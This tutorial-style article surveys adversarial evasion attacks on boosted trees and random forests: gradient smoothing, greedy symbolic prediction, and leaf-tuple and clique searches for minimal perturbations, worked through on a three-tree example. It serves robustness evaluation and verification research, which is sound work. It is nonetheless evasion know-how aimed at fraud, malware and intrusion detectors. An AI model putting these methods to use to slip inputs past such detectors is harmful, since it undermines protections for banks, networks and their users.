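# Adversarial Attacks on Tree Ensembles: Searching Combinations of Leaves in Boosted Trees and Random Forests

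## Tree ensembles and the smallest change that fools them

An adversarial attack on a tree ensemble is a method for finding a small change to an input that makes the model misclassify it. A tree ensemble is a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. The two main kinds, boosted trees and random forests, are popular for tabular data, meaning records with a fixed list of features, such as payment amount or file size.

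Many of these records come from settings where someone has a reason to cheat. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a robustness benchmark for fraud and credit-risk models, includes the boosted-tree library XGBoost because boosted trees are still common in production fraud detection. For malware, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides features and labels for more than 3.2 million files, and benchmark classifiers built with LightGBM, another boosted-tree library. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) describes tree ensembles as the strongest and most widely used option for detecting intrusions from summary features of network traffic.

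Trees no longer lead on tabular data in general. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared three families of model on 1,815 datasets. Boosted trees came first on 31.6% of them, neural networks on 33.9%, and TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables, on 34.5%. The comparison used default settings and only datasets small enough for TabPFN, so the results may not apply to large tables. Boosted trees tended to win where the features had skewed distributions, and they trained much faster than the neural networks. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) found that boosted trees were still competitive, but that deep learning was catching up when it had more computing time and could combine several models.

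### From threshold tests to a score

An input to a decision tree starts at the root node. Each internal node tests one feature, such as "is a at most 6?". An input that passes the test goes to the left child, and any other input goes to the right child. This repeats until the input reaches a leaf, a node with no children, which holds a number. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) uses this convention. Other papers use "less than" instead of "at most", which matters only when a feature value equals a threshold.

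Every tree in the ensemble routes the input independently of the others. The score is the sum of the leaf values:

score(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

Here K is the number of trees and f_t(x) is the value of the leaf that x reaches in tree t. The predicted class f(x) is the sign of the score. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) use the same definition, with a threshold of zero, in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. They leave out "oblique" trees, whose tests combine several features, because ensembles seldom use them.

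### Boosting and bagging

Boosted trees and random forests differ in how training produces the leaf values.

Boosting fits the trees in turn, each one to the errors that the earlier trees have left. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, give the value of a leaf as

w = −G / (H + λ)

where G and H are the sums, over the training examples in that leaf, of the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the current prediction. The constant λ keeps leaf values small. If the loss is half the squared error, the formula becomes the sum of the remaining errors divided by the number of examples plus λ. Suppose a leaf holds three examples that the current ensemble underestimates by 2, 1 and 3. With λ = 1 its value is 6/4 = 1.5. The algorithm then multiplies this by a learning rate, often 0.1 or less, so that the leaf adds only 0.15 and later trees have room to improve the fit.

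In classification, the trees still output numbers. The scikit-learn user guide *Ensembles* explains that a boosted classifier adds the tree outputs to a base value and passes the total through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The sigmoid exceeds one half exactly when its input exceeds zero, so the sign of the total determines the class. Adding the base value to every leaf of the first tree gives the same predictions, so it doesn't need to be handled separately.

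Bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", fits its trees independently. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, draws random samples with replacement from the training set, each as large as the original, and grows a tree on each sample. Each sample repeats some examples and leaves out about 37% of the training set. The trees therefore differ, and combining them cancels part of their individual error. In Breiman's tests with 50 trees, bagging cut the error rate of a single classification tree by 6% to 77%, depending on the dataset. A random forest can make its trees differ further by considering only a random subset of the features at each split.

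A forest averages its trees where a boosted model sums them, but for the predicted class the difference disappears. Let p_t be the probability of the positive class stored in the leaf that x reaches in tree t. The forest predicts the positive class when the average of the p_t exceeds 1/2, which is the same condition as

(p₁ − ½) + (p₂ − ½) + … + (p_K − ½) > 0

So we can give each leaf the value p − ½ and add these values across the trees. If the trees vote instead, each leaf gets +1 or −1. Scikit-learn averages probabilities. Breiman found virtually the same error rate under both rules, but they can still disagree on a single input. For example, if three trees give probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the average is about 0.57 and the prediction is positive, but two of the three trees vote for the negative class. An attack therefore has to use the leaf values that match the model's rule.

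*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses this common form to handle both kinds of ensemble with one algorithm. Once training has ended, an attacker faces a set of thresholds and leaf values, and how they were produced no longer matters.

### An example with three trees

The following ensemble has two numerical features, a and b, and three trees. It is small enough to check by hand.

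| Tree | Condition | Leaf | Value | Reached by (1, 3)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ≤ 6 | 1 | −2 | yes |
| 1 | a > 6 | 2 | +2 | |
| 2 | b ≤ 5 | 3 | −1 | yes |
| 2 | b > 5 | 4 | +2 | |
| 3 | a ≤ 3 | 5 | +1 | yes |
| 3 | a > 3 and b ≤ 4 | 6 | −2 | |
| 3 | a > 3 and b > 4 | 7 | +4 | |

Suppose the input (a, b) = (1, 3) belongs to the negative class. It reaches leaves 1, 3 and 5, so its score is −2 − 1 + 1 = −2 and the model classifies it correctly. An attacker who wants the other class needs a positive score.

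The features interact. Raising only a to 4 moves the input from leaf 5 to leaf 6, and the score falls to −5. Raising only b to 5 changes no leaf, so the score stays at −2. Making both changes moves the input to leaf 7, and the score becomes −2 − 1 + 4 = +1. An attacker who tested each change separately would have rejected both.

### Measuring the change

The victim input, x0, is the correctly classified input that the attacker starts from. An adversarial example is a changed version of x0 that the model puts in a different class. In the example ensemble, (4, 5) is an adversarial example for (1, 3). Some definitions also set a maximum distance from x0. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) counts only changed inputs within a limit that the user picks. Kantchelian and colleagues set no limit and search for the nearest adversarial example.

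"Nearest" depends on a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. Four norms are in common use, and Kantchelian and colleagues describe the kind of change each one encourages. The last column gives the size, under each norm, of the change from (1, 3) to (4, 5), which adds 3 to a and 2 to b.

| Norm | What it measures | Changes it favours | Size of the example change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | few features, by any amount | 2 |
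| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | few features, by limited amounts | 5 |
| L2 | Euclidean length of the change | small changes over more features | √13 ≈ 3.6 |
| L∞ | largest single change | small changes spread evenly | 3 |

The choice of norm should reflect which changes are hard for the attacker. L0 suits cases where changing a field is hard regardless of the size of the change, and it can be weighted to reflect that some fields are harder to change than others. L∞ suits an attacker who can shift every feature a little. It is useless for features that can only be 0 or 1, since any change to them has size 1. Except for L0, the norms also depend on units, because a change of 1 may be tiny for a payment in dollars and enormous for an interest rate. Zaro therefore rescales the features before setting a limit.

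With a norm fixed, the minimal perturbation is

r* = min ‖δ‖ subject to f(x0 + δ) ≠ f(x0)

where δ is the vector of changes to the features. A large r* means that the model's answer at x0 is hard to overturn.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and exact values

An attack searches for a δ that satisfies the constraint. Any δ it finds gives an upper bound on r*, since the nearest adversarial example cannot be further away than one already found. The input (4, 5) shows that r* is at most 3 under L∞, though a better attack might find a closer example. An attack that finds nothing proves nothing about the model, because the search may have missed an adversarial example.

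A verifier proves that no adversarial example exists within some distance of x0, and that distance is a lower bound on r*. In the example ensemble, the input stays in leaves 1, 3 and 5 and the score stays at −2 as long as a ≤ 3 and b ≤ 5. To leave this region from (1, 3), either a or b must rise by more than 2, so no change of size 2 or less in the L1, L2 or L∞ norm can succeed.

At (1, 5.01) the input reaches leaves 1, 4 and 5, and the score is −2 + 2 + 1 = +1. Only b has changed, by 2.01, so the distance is 2.01 under all three of those norms and r* lies between 2 and 2.01. The attacker can bring b as close to 5 as they like, so the two bounds meet at r* = 2. No adversarial example attains this limit, because b = 5 still leads to leaf 3. Under L0, r* = 1 because changing one feature is enough.

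Given enough time, an exact method closes this gap for any ensemble. Chen and colleagues point out that it need only decide whether an adversarial example exists within distance ε of x0. If one exists, r* is at most ε; otherwise, r* is larger. Repeatedly halving the interval that contains r* narrows down its value. A faster verifier may also return "unknown", so it gives only a lower bound on r*. Exact methods can be slow because the problem is hard. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether any input gets a positive score is NP-complete for general tree ensembles, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

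Zaro's tests on intrusion detectors show how the bounds work together over many inputs. The attacker tries to disguise hostile traffic by changing 42 of the 82 features, each by at most 0.5 on a rescaled logarithmic scale, enough to multiply a typical feature by about five. A random forest still detected 99.3% of the hostile traffic after a heuristic search that tried values on either side of the trees' thresholds. That result could have come from a robust model or a weak search. An exact solver then put the worst case between 98.8% and 99.3%, and could not narrow the range further because it left some inputs undecided. The forest was therefore hard to evade under those limits, though Zaro suspects that many of its splits use features the attacker was not allowed to change.

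### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in the access they need. A white-box attack can read every test, threshold and leaf value in the trees, as in the table of the example ensemble. A black-box attack can only submit inputs and see the model's output. In the score-based version, also called soft-label, the model returns its score or a probability. In the hard-label version, it returns only the predicted class.

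White-box access is a reasonable assumption when the aim is to measure a model's robustness rather than to imitate a particular criminal, even though a bank does not publish its fraud model. Kantchelian and colleagues deliberately put no limit on the attacker's information for this reason. The owner of a model can always run a white-box test on it. Black-box results depend on both the model and how much the attacker learns through queries, so they can make a fragile model look safe.

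In the example ensemble, an attacker learns a different amount from each kind of access. A white-box attacker can see that b > 5 replaces leaf 3 with leaf 4 and adds 3 to the score. A score-based attacker who tries (4, 3) sees the score drop from −2 to −5 and learns that this step made things worse. A hard-label attacker who tries the same point sees only "negative", the same label as the victim input. If the attacker tries a smaller step, to (2, 3), even the score stays at −2.

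## Why gradient-based attacks fail on trees, and what can replace the gradient

Most white-box attacks on neural networks follow a gradient: the list of derivatives that gives, for each feature, how fast the output changes as that feature changes. A standard example is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

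x ← Π( x + α · sgn(∇L(x)) )

L is the loss, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability, and ∇L(x) is its gradient with respect to the input. sgn keeps only the sign of each derivative, so every feature moves by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. Π then moves the input back within the permitted distance of the victim input. The attack repeats this step many times.

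PGD therefore needs the derivatives at the current point to predict how a step of size α will change the loss. Neural networks usually meet this condition. When Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, runs on the same network and image ended at similar losses.

### A derivative of zero

If an input does not lie exactly on a threshold of the ensemble, a small enough change to it leaves the outcome of every test in every tree the same. The input reaches the same leaves, so the score stays constant and all its derivatives are zero. At a threshold where the score jumps, the derivative does not exist. The loss depends on the input only through the score, so away from the thresholds its gradient is also zero. PGD therefore never leaves its starting point, and restarting it from random points amounts to random guessing.

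Despite its name, gradient boosting doesn't provide the gradient an attacker needs. Training uses derivatives of the loss with respect to the model's prediction, but a gradient-based attack needs derivatives with respect to the input.

An attacker might try to get around the problem with a finite difference, which divides the change in score by the size of a small test step. For feature b of the example ensemble, at the victim input (1, 3), this is

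[score(1, 3 + h) − score(1, 3)] / h

With a fixed at 1, the score is −2 for b up to 5 and +1 above that. The estimate is zero for h up to 2, then jumps to 3/2.5 = 1.2 at h = 2.5. For feature a, even the sign depends on h. The estimate is zero up to h = 2, −1 at h = 3, and +1/6 at h = 6. Each estimate only compares the scores at two points, so it doesn't give a slope that an attack could follow.

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured how badly this misleads an evaluation. They used ZOO, which estimates gradients by finite differences, to attack an XGBoost model that detects phishing addresses. Their robustness index is the model's accuracy under attack, averaged over perturbation limits from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. The index was 0.980 under ZOO, almost the same as the accuracy of 0.981 without any attack. It fell to 0.362 under Square Attack,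 which makes random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. ZOO was allowed about 980 queries per input at each limit, compared with 150 for Square Attack. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps made no difference on this dataset.

ZOO failed less completely in other tests. On one network-intrusion dataset, letting ZOO test more features per call lowered XGBoost's index from 0.964 to 0.852, probably because some test steps crossed thresholds. ZOO also had some effect on random forests, which Rajhans and Khawarey attribute to smoother boundaries from averaging. A forest is still a step function, so "smoother" can only mean more and smaller steps. Their forest was also deeper than the XGBoost model on the phishing data (up to 12 levels versus 6), which may have given ZOO more thresholds to cross.

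### Smoothing the thresholds

A white-box attacker can build a copy of the ensemble that does have a gradient. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, replace each hard test by a sigmoid. At a node that tests whether feature j exceeds a threshold v, the input takes the "yes" branch with weight

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x_j − v) / (τ σ_j)))

and the "no" branch with weight 1 − q. Here σ_j is the standard deviation of feature j in the training data. Dividing by it puts features with different units, such as dollars and percentages, on a common scale. The input now reaches every leaf to some degree. The output of a smoothed tree is the sum of its leaf values, each multiplied by the weights along the path to that leaf. For tree 2 of the example ensemble this gives −1 · (1 − q) + 2 · q.

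The temperature τ controls how gradual the transition is. Suppose σ is 1 for both features. At τ = 1, the derivatives of the smoothed score at (1, 3) are about −0.12 for a and +0.46 for b, so a gradient step correctly raises b, even though b is still 2 below the threshold that matters. At τ = 0.1, both derivatives are about 0.00000006 in size, so an ordinary gradient step hardly moves the input. An attack that uses only their signs can still work until rounding turns the derivatives into zero.

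A high temperature also causes a problem, because the smoothed copy stops resembling the original. At (2.9, 4.9) the original score is −2, since the input has crossed no threshold that changes a leaf. The smoothed score there is +0.20 at τ = 1, so an attacker who trusted the copy would wrongly report success. At τ = 0.1 the smoothed score is −0.39, which has the correct sign.

Castiglione and colleagues saw both effects in their tests. Very low temperatures weakened the attack because the sigmoids were nearly flat. On the German Credit data, a temperature of 1 also weakened it, because inputs that fooled the smoothed model did not fool the original one. The best values were about 0.05 for German Credit, 0.1 for Adult Salary and 0.03 for Breast Cancer, so an attacker has to tune the temperature for each model.

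Computing the full gradient means visiting every node, and the number of nodes can double with each level of depth. To handle larger ensembles, Castiglione and colleagues sample one path through each tree, choosing each branch with probability equal to its weight, so the work per tree grows with its depth instead of its number of nodes. Each path is sampled with probability Q, the product of the weights along it. Because ∇Q = Q · ∇log Q, the sampled value of (leaf value) · ∇log Q equals the tree's full gradient on average. One path gives a noisy estimate, but the noise partly cancels across many trees.

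They also measure the permitted change in percentiles. With a limit of ε = 0.2, a feature at its median may move anywhere between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the training data. The following table gives the accuracy, in percent, of XGBoost models under that limit. NES estimates a gradient from the scores of random nearby inputs, and GenAttack is a genetic algorithm.

| Dataset | No attack | Smoothed trees, full gradient | NES | GenAttack | Random changes |
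|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 75.3 | 42.3 | 41.5 | 25.4 | 72.9 |
| Adult Salary | 85.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 44.7 |
| Breast Cancer | 96.0 | 7.6 | 9.1 | 7.4 | 84.5 |

The smoothed gradient is clearly informative, since it does far better than random changes. But on German Credit, GenAttack fooled the model on many inputs where the smoothed attack failed. The limits are also so generous that random changes alone nearly halved the accuracy on Adult Salary, so these results are weak evidence of how close the nearest adversarial example is.

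The main advantage is speed. In the runs summarized in the table, the full-gradient attack was 1.5 to 5 times faster than NES and 55 to 270 times faster than GenAttack. Castiglione and colleagues say the advantage over NES is more than tenfold, but in their measured times only path sampling on Adult Salary is that much faster.

Smoothing also leaves nearly flat areas where the search can stall. Adding random noise to one feature at each step helped the attack on some datasets. For XGBoost on German Credit at ε = 0.2, the noise lowered accuracy under attack from 42.5% to 36.3%.

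Because the two models can disagree, the attacker has to check every success on the original trees. Lucic and Haned (2019), in *FOCUS*, build this check into the search itself. Their aim is to explain decisions, for example by finding the smallest change that would have turned a refused loan into an approved one, but the optimisation problem is the same. They minimise

[original model still predicts the old class] · (smoothed probability of the old class) + β · distance

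where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise, and β sets the importance of a small change. As long as the original prediction stands, the smoothed gradient pushes the input towards the other class. Once the original prediction flips, only the distance term remains, and it pulls the input back towards its starting point.

This worked for every input in all 42 of their experimental settings, although they chose the parameters partly to achieve that. The smoothed copies gave the same class as the original models on only 70% to 95% of inputs, so the check was necessary. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a similar technique for neural networks with a non-differentiable component, in which the exact model is run forwards and a differentiable stand-in is used only to compute the gradient.

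An attacker can also attack a separate model and hope that the result transfers. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) generates adversarial examples for a neural network and feeds them to a random forest. A smoothed copy has the advantage of keeping the target model's thresholds and leaf values.

Zhang and colleagues describe gradient-based attacks as not applicable to tree ensembles, which is correct for attacks that use the ensemble's own gradient, because that gradient is zero wherever it exists. An attack can instead follow the gradient of a smoothed copy of the ensemble. This gradient is only an approximation, so the attack gives an upper bound on r* only after its result has been confirmed on the original model.

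### Walking through a single tree

An attacker who can read the trees can also work without derivatives. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) gives a method for a single decision tree. It starts at the leaf that the victim input reaches, climbs to the parent node, and searches the subtree on the other side for a leaf with a different class. If there is none, it climbs another level and searches again. Once it finds such a leaf, it changes the features that keep the input from reaching it. The implementation in the software library ART, described in the notebook *ART decision tree classifier attack*, changes only those features and moves each one past its threshold by 0.001 by default.

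The changes are often small, because neighbouring leaves share most of their tests. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Papernot and colleagues report an average L1 change of 1.05%, compared with 11.5% for their attacks on other types of model. But the method does not look for the smallest change. In tree 3 of the example ensemble, taken alone, the input (3.1, 3) reaches leaf 6, which has the value −2. The neighbouring leaf 7 has the value +4, so the walk stops there and raises b from 3 to just above 4. Lowering a from 3.1 to 3, a change about ten times smaller, would have reached leaf 5, which also has a positive value.

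The greater difficulty is that an ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees. Applying the walk to tree 1 at the victim input (1, 3) raises a to just above 6 and changes that tree's output from −2 to +2. But the same change moves the input from leaf 5 to leaf 6 in tree 3, and the total is still −1. Applying the walk to tree 2 instead raises b to just above 5, and the total becomes +1.

Lucic and Haned compared their method with Feature Tweaking, which extends this idea to ensembles. For each tree, Feature Tweaking moves the input just far enough to enter each leaf that predicts another class, then keeps the nearest result that also changes the ensemble's prediction. In some settings it found no valid change for part of the inputs. When it did find one, its average distance was significantly smaller than that of the smoothed search in 8 of 36 settings and significantly larger in 20.

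### Trying every single-feature change at once

Kantchelian and colleagues take account of all the trees together. Their approximate attack is a greedy search: it finds the single-feature change that raises the score most, applies it, and repeats until the class flips. (For a victim input with a positive score, it lowers the score instead.)

The thresholds divide each feature's values into a finite number of intervals, and the score is constant within each interval. So the attacker could try one value from each interval and run the whole ensemble every time, but this is slow for large models. One of the boosted models that Kantchelian and colleagues tested has 1,000 trees of depth 4, with up to 15 tests per tree. The attacker would have up to 15,000 values to try, at around 4,000 tests each, or about 60 million tests in total.

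Their faster method, symbolic prediction, gets the same information from one pass through each tree. Instead of a fixed input, it sends down the tree a set of conditions that stands for "the current input with at most one feature changed". At each node it follows

- the branch that the current input would take
- the other branch too, if changing a single feature is enough to get there.

The algorithm abandons a branch as soon as its conditions contradict each other or require changes to two features. At each leaf that requires a change, it records the feature, the interval of values that leads there, and the resulting change in that tree's output. After the pass, it sorts these records by feature and interval and adds up the changes across the trees.

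For the victim input (1, 3) of the example ensemble, which has a score of −2, the pass gives the following results.

| Single change | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 < a ≤ 6 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −5 |
| a > 6 | +4 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| b > 5 | 0 | +3 | 0 | +1 |

The best change is to raise b above 5. This flips the class, so the greedy search stops after one round with an L0 distance of 1, the minimum. The pass drops leaf 7 because reaching it from (1, 3) requires changing both a and b.

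A round takes O(|f| log |f|) time, where |f|, the size of the model, is proportional to the total number of tests. The logarithm comes from copying the conditions at each node and sorting the records. For the model with 15,000 tests, |f| log |f| is about 210,000, roughly 300 times less than trying every value separately, ignoring constant factors. The method saves this time by not running every tree again for every candidate value. Both running times are polynomial, although Kantchelian and colleagues call the improvement exponential. The speedup was large enough that they could also use the attack to generate examples during training.

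In this form, symbolic prediction is suitable only for L0 attacks. It ranks changes by their effect on the score and ignores how far the feature has to move, which is right only when every change to a feature counts equally, whatever its size. Even under L0, the result is only an upper bound on the number of features that must change, because the best first change may not belong to the smallest set of changes that works.

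For other norms, Zhang and colleagues tested a search that starts from an adversarial example and changes one feature at a time to bring it closer to the victim input. On boosted trees for MNIST, it stopped at an average L2 distance of 0.229. A slower search, which tried to move the example into every other leaf of every tree, reached 0.081. Several features can jointly determine whether an input reaches a leaf, so the one-feature search never gets to some of the leaves that would bring the example closer.

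## Turning inputs into combinations of leaves

The searches described so far change an input and then check which leaves it reaches. In the attack by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker chooses the leaves first and then works out which inputs reach them. The method uses geometry that Chen and colleagues developed to verify models. This geometry replaces an infinite set of inputs with a finite list of leaf combinations, each with one score and one distance from the victim input.

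### The box of a leaf

Every test on the path to a leaf limits one feature from one side. Together the tests leave one interval for each feature, so the inputs that reach the leaf fill an axis-aligned box:

B = (l₁, r₁] × (l₂, r₂] × … × (l_d, r_d]

Here d is the number of features, and l_j and r_j are the lower and upper limits on feature j. The interval (l_j, r_j] excludes l_j and includes r_j because the tests have the "at most" form.

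One pass down the tree finds all the boxes. At the root, every interval runs from −∞ to ∞. Suppose a node tests whether feature j is at most η. The left child gets the parent's box with r_j lowered to η, and the right child gets it with l_j raised to η, unless the existing limit is tighter. Each test changes only one feature's interval, so a leaf eight tests deep restricts at most eight features. In a model of MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, at least 776 pixels can take any value without moving the input out of that leaf.

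In tree 3 of the example ensemble, leaf 5 has the box a ≤ 3 with any b, leaf 6 has a > 3 and b ≤ 4, and leaf 7 has a > 3 and b > 4. These boxes cover the whole plane without overlapping, because every input reaches exactly one leaf of a tree.

### One leaf from each tree

A leaf tuple is a choice of one leaf from each of the K trees. An input reaches all of these leaves exactly when it lies in all K boxes, so the tuple's region is the intersection of those boxes. For each feature, the lower limit of the intersection is the largest of the K lower limits, and the upper limit is the smallest of the K upper limits. The intersection is therefore also a box, or is empty if any feature's lower limit is at or above its upper limit.

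A tuple is valid if its intersection contains at least one input. In the example ensemble, the tuple (1, 3, 7) is valid. Leaf 1 requires a ≤ 6, leaf 3 requires b ≤ 5, and leaf 7 requires a > 3 and b > 4, so the intersection is the box 3 < a ≤ 6, 4 < b ≤ 5, which contains the adversarial example (4, 5). The tuple (1, 4, 6) is invalid because leaf 4 requires b > 5 and leaf 6 requires b ≤ 4. Chen and colleagues use "valid" more narrowly, for tuples that some input within a fixed distance of the victim input can reach.

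All inputs in a tuple's box reach the same leaves, so they all have the same score, the sum of the K leaf values. For a victim input with a negative score, the search for the minimal perturbation becomes

r* = min dist(C, x0) over all valid tuples C with score(C) > 0

The validity condition is essential because some tuples contain leaves that no single input can reach together. For example, the leaf values of the tuple (2, 4, 5) add up to +5, but no input can have both a > 6 and a ≤ 3.

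Models with more than two classes fit the same form. Such a model usually has a separate group of trees for each class and predicts the class with the highest total. To compare the victim's class with one rival class, the attacker takes both groups and reverses the sign of every leaf value in the victim's group. The sum is positive when the rival class has the higher total. Repeating this for every rival class and keeping the nearest result gives r*.

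### The distance to a tuple

The nearest point of a box is easy to find because the box limits each feature separately. Moving one coordinate closer to the victim input never forces another one further away, so the best point has every coordinate as close as its interval allows. An attacker can "clip" the victim input to the box:

- if x0_j is below l_j, set z_j = l_j
- if x0_j is above r_j, set z_j = r_j
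- otherwise, leave z_j = x0_j.

The distance to the tuple is the norm of z − x0, which takes O(d) time to compute, one step per feature. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives this rule for every norm from L0 to L∞. For the tuple (1, 3, 7), clipping the input x0 = (1, 3) raises a from 1 to 3 and b from 3 to 4, so the L1 distance is 2 + 1 = 3.

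The clipped point (3, 4) isn't in the box, which requires a > 3 and b > 4. A feature that has to rise must go slightly past its lower limit l_j, so the distance is an infimum that no input in the box attains. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues add a small constant to l_j in one of their searches. A feature that has to fall can stop exactly at r_j, which is in the box.

The open edge matters in two situations. If the permitted distance exactly equals the infimum, there may be no adversarial example within it, although there is one within any larger distance. Under L0, clipping can also miss a change. From (3, 3), reaching leaf 6 requires raising a slightly, but the clipped value of a is still 3. An L0 attack should therefore count the features that lie outside their half-open intervals, including any exactly on a lower limit.

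### All the tuples of the example

The example ensemble has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 leaf tuples. The distances in the table are L1 distances from the victim input (1, 3).

| Tuple | Inputs that reach it | Sum of leaf values | Distance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 5) | a ≤ 3, b ≤ 5 | −2 | 0 | victim's own tuple |
| (1, 3, 6) | 3 < a ≤ 6, b ≤ 4 | −5 | 2 | valid |
| (1, 3, 7) | 3 < a ≤ 6, 4 < b ≤ 5 | +1 | 3 | adversarial |
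| (1, 4, 5) | a ≤ 3, b > 5 | +1 | 2 | adversarial |
| (1, 4, 6) | none | −2 | – | invalid |
| (1, 4, 7) | 3 < a ≤ 6, b > 5 | +4 | 4 | adversarial |
| (2, 3, 5) | none | +2 | – | invalid |
| (2, 3, 6) | a > 6, b ≤ 4 | −1 | 5 | valid |
| (2, 3, 7) | a > 6, 4 < b ≤ 5 | +5 | 6 | adversarial |
| (2, 4, 5) | none | +5 | – | invalid |
| (2, 4, 6) | none | +2 | – | invalid |
| (2, 4, 7) | a > 6, b > 5 | +8 | 7 | adversarial |

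Eight tuples are valid, and five of them are adversarial. The nearest adversarial tuple is (1, 4, 5), at distance 2, which matches the r* found earlier. The tuple with the highest score, (2, 4, 7), is also the furthest away, so an attack that only maximised the score would give a poor bound.

The ranking depends on the norm. Under L2, (1, 4, 5) is still the nearest, at a distance of 2, compared with √5 ≈ 2.24 for (1, 3, 7). Under L∞, (1, 3, 7), (1, 4, 5) and (1, 4, 7) all tie at 2.

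A realistic model has too many leaf tuples to list in a table like this. An ensemble of 1,000 trees with 16 leaves each has 16^1000 tuples, a number with more than 1,200 digits. The leaf-tuple attack therefore checks only a few, moving greedily from one adversarial tuple to another that differs in a single leaf.

### Why it is enough to compare pairs

The search is simpler because, if every two boxes in a collection overlap, all of them share a common point. Chen and colleagues prove this by looking at one feature at a time.

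Suppose that every two of the K intervals (l₁, r₁], …, (l_K, r_K] on a line overlap. Let L be the largest lower limit, from interval i, and R the smallest upper limit, from interval j. Intervals i and j overlap, so some point is above L and at most R, which means that L < R. Any such point is above every lower limit and at most every upper limit, so it lies in all K intervals.

Two boxes overlap exactly when their intervals overlap in every feature. If every pair of the K boxes overlaps, then by the argument for intervals, each feature has a value that lies in all K boxes' intervals for that feature. An input with these values lies in all K boxes, because a box constrains each feature separately.

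Other shapes don't have this property. For example, three thin strips laid along the sides of a triangle overlap in pairs at the corners, but no point lies in all three. Oblique trees, whose tests combine several features, can produce such regions, so the method would need a different validity check for these trees.

### Valid tuples as cliques in a graph

Because checking pairs of leaves is enough, Chen and colleagues can restate the problem in terms of a graph. Each leaf of each tree is a vertex, and an edge joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. The valid tuples are exactly the cliques of size K, meaning sets of K vertices in which every two are joined. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so a clique of size K has one leaf from each of the K trees. Its boxes overlap in pairs, so by the result above they share a point. Conversely, the boxes of a valid tuple all contain a common input,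 so every two overlap and the leaves form a clique.

The graph of the example ensemble has 7 vertices. There are 16 pairs of leaves from different trees, and an edge joins every pair except leaves 2 and 5, whose conditions on a conflict, and leaves 4 and 6, whose conditions on b conflict. Each missing edge rules out two tuples, so 12 − 4 = 8 tuples remain.

One way to list the cliques is to add the trees one at a time. Chen and colleagues start with the leaves of two trees, keep the pairs that overlap, and store the intersection of each pair as a box. They do the same with these boxes and the leaves of the third tree, and continue until they have used all the trees. In the example, trees 1 and 2 give four boxes, and combining these with the three leaves of tree 3 gives eight. The method discards an impossible combination as soon as it appears, along with every larger combination that would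 contain it. Stopping the merging early gives a bound on r* instead of its exact value.

For the L∞ norm, the graph can also enforce the distance limit. The inputs within L∞ distance ε of the victim input form a box, so the attacker can delete every leaf that this box doesn't touch. The leaves in any remaining clique of size K then share an input within the limit. In the example, any limit below 2 keeps only leaves 1, 3 and 5, which form a single clique with a score of −2, so no adversarial example exists within that limit. A limit of 2.01 removes only leaf 2. The remaining graph has five cliques of size 3, and the best, (1, 4, 7), has a score of +4.

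Under L1 and L2 this filter is too weak, because the set of inputs within the limit isn't a box. For example, leaf 4 is at L1 distance 2 from the victim input and leaf 7 is at distance 3, but the tuple (1, 4, 7) is at distance 4. With a limit of 3.5, all three leaves are within the limit even though the tuple is beyond it. An attack under these norms therefore has to compute the distance to the tuple's combined box.

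### Cases with fast exact algorithms

A single tree is easy to attack because each tuple is one leaf. The attacker can compute the distance to each leaf of the other class and keep the smallest. With n leaves and d features, this takes O(nd) time. For L∞, Chen and colleagues reduce this to O(n) by tracking the largest change needed so far while walking down the tree.

For tree 3 alone and the input (3.1, 3), this scan finds leaf 5, at distance 0.1, which the walk through neighbouring leaves missed.

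The next simplest models are boosted stumps, ensembles in which every tree has a single test. Zhang and colleagues, citing Andriushchenko and Hein's *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), say that the exact robustness of these models can be computed in polynomial time. That result is for L∞, where each feature can move by up to ε regardless of the others. Each stump reads one feature, so the score is a sum of functions, one for each feature. The attacker can therefore find the best value of each feature separately and add up the results. This takes O(T log T) time for T stumps, mostly to sort the thresholds.

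Trees 1 and 2 of the example are stumps, and without tree 3 the victim input scores −3. With an L∞ limit of 3, a can rise only to 4, so tree 1 still gives −2. Feature b can rise to 6, which changes the output of tree 2 to +2. The total of 0 is not positive, so the attack fails. Once the limit exceeds 5, a can also cross its threshold and the total becomes +4, so the minimal perturbation of this smaller ensemble is 5.

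The L0 problem is also easy for stumps. The attacker computes the most that changing each feature could raise the score, then changes the features with the largest gains first. Wang and colleagues give a running time of O(T + d log d).

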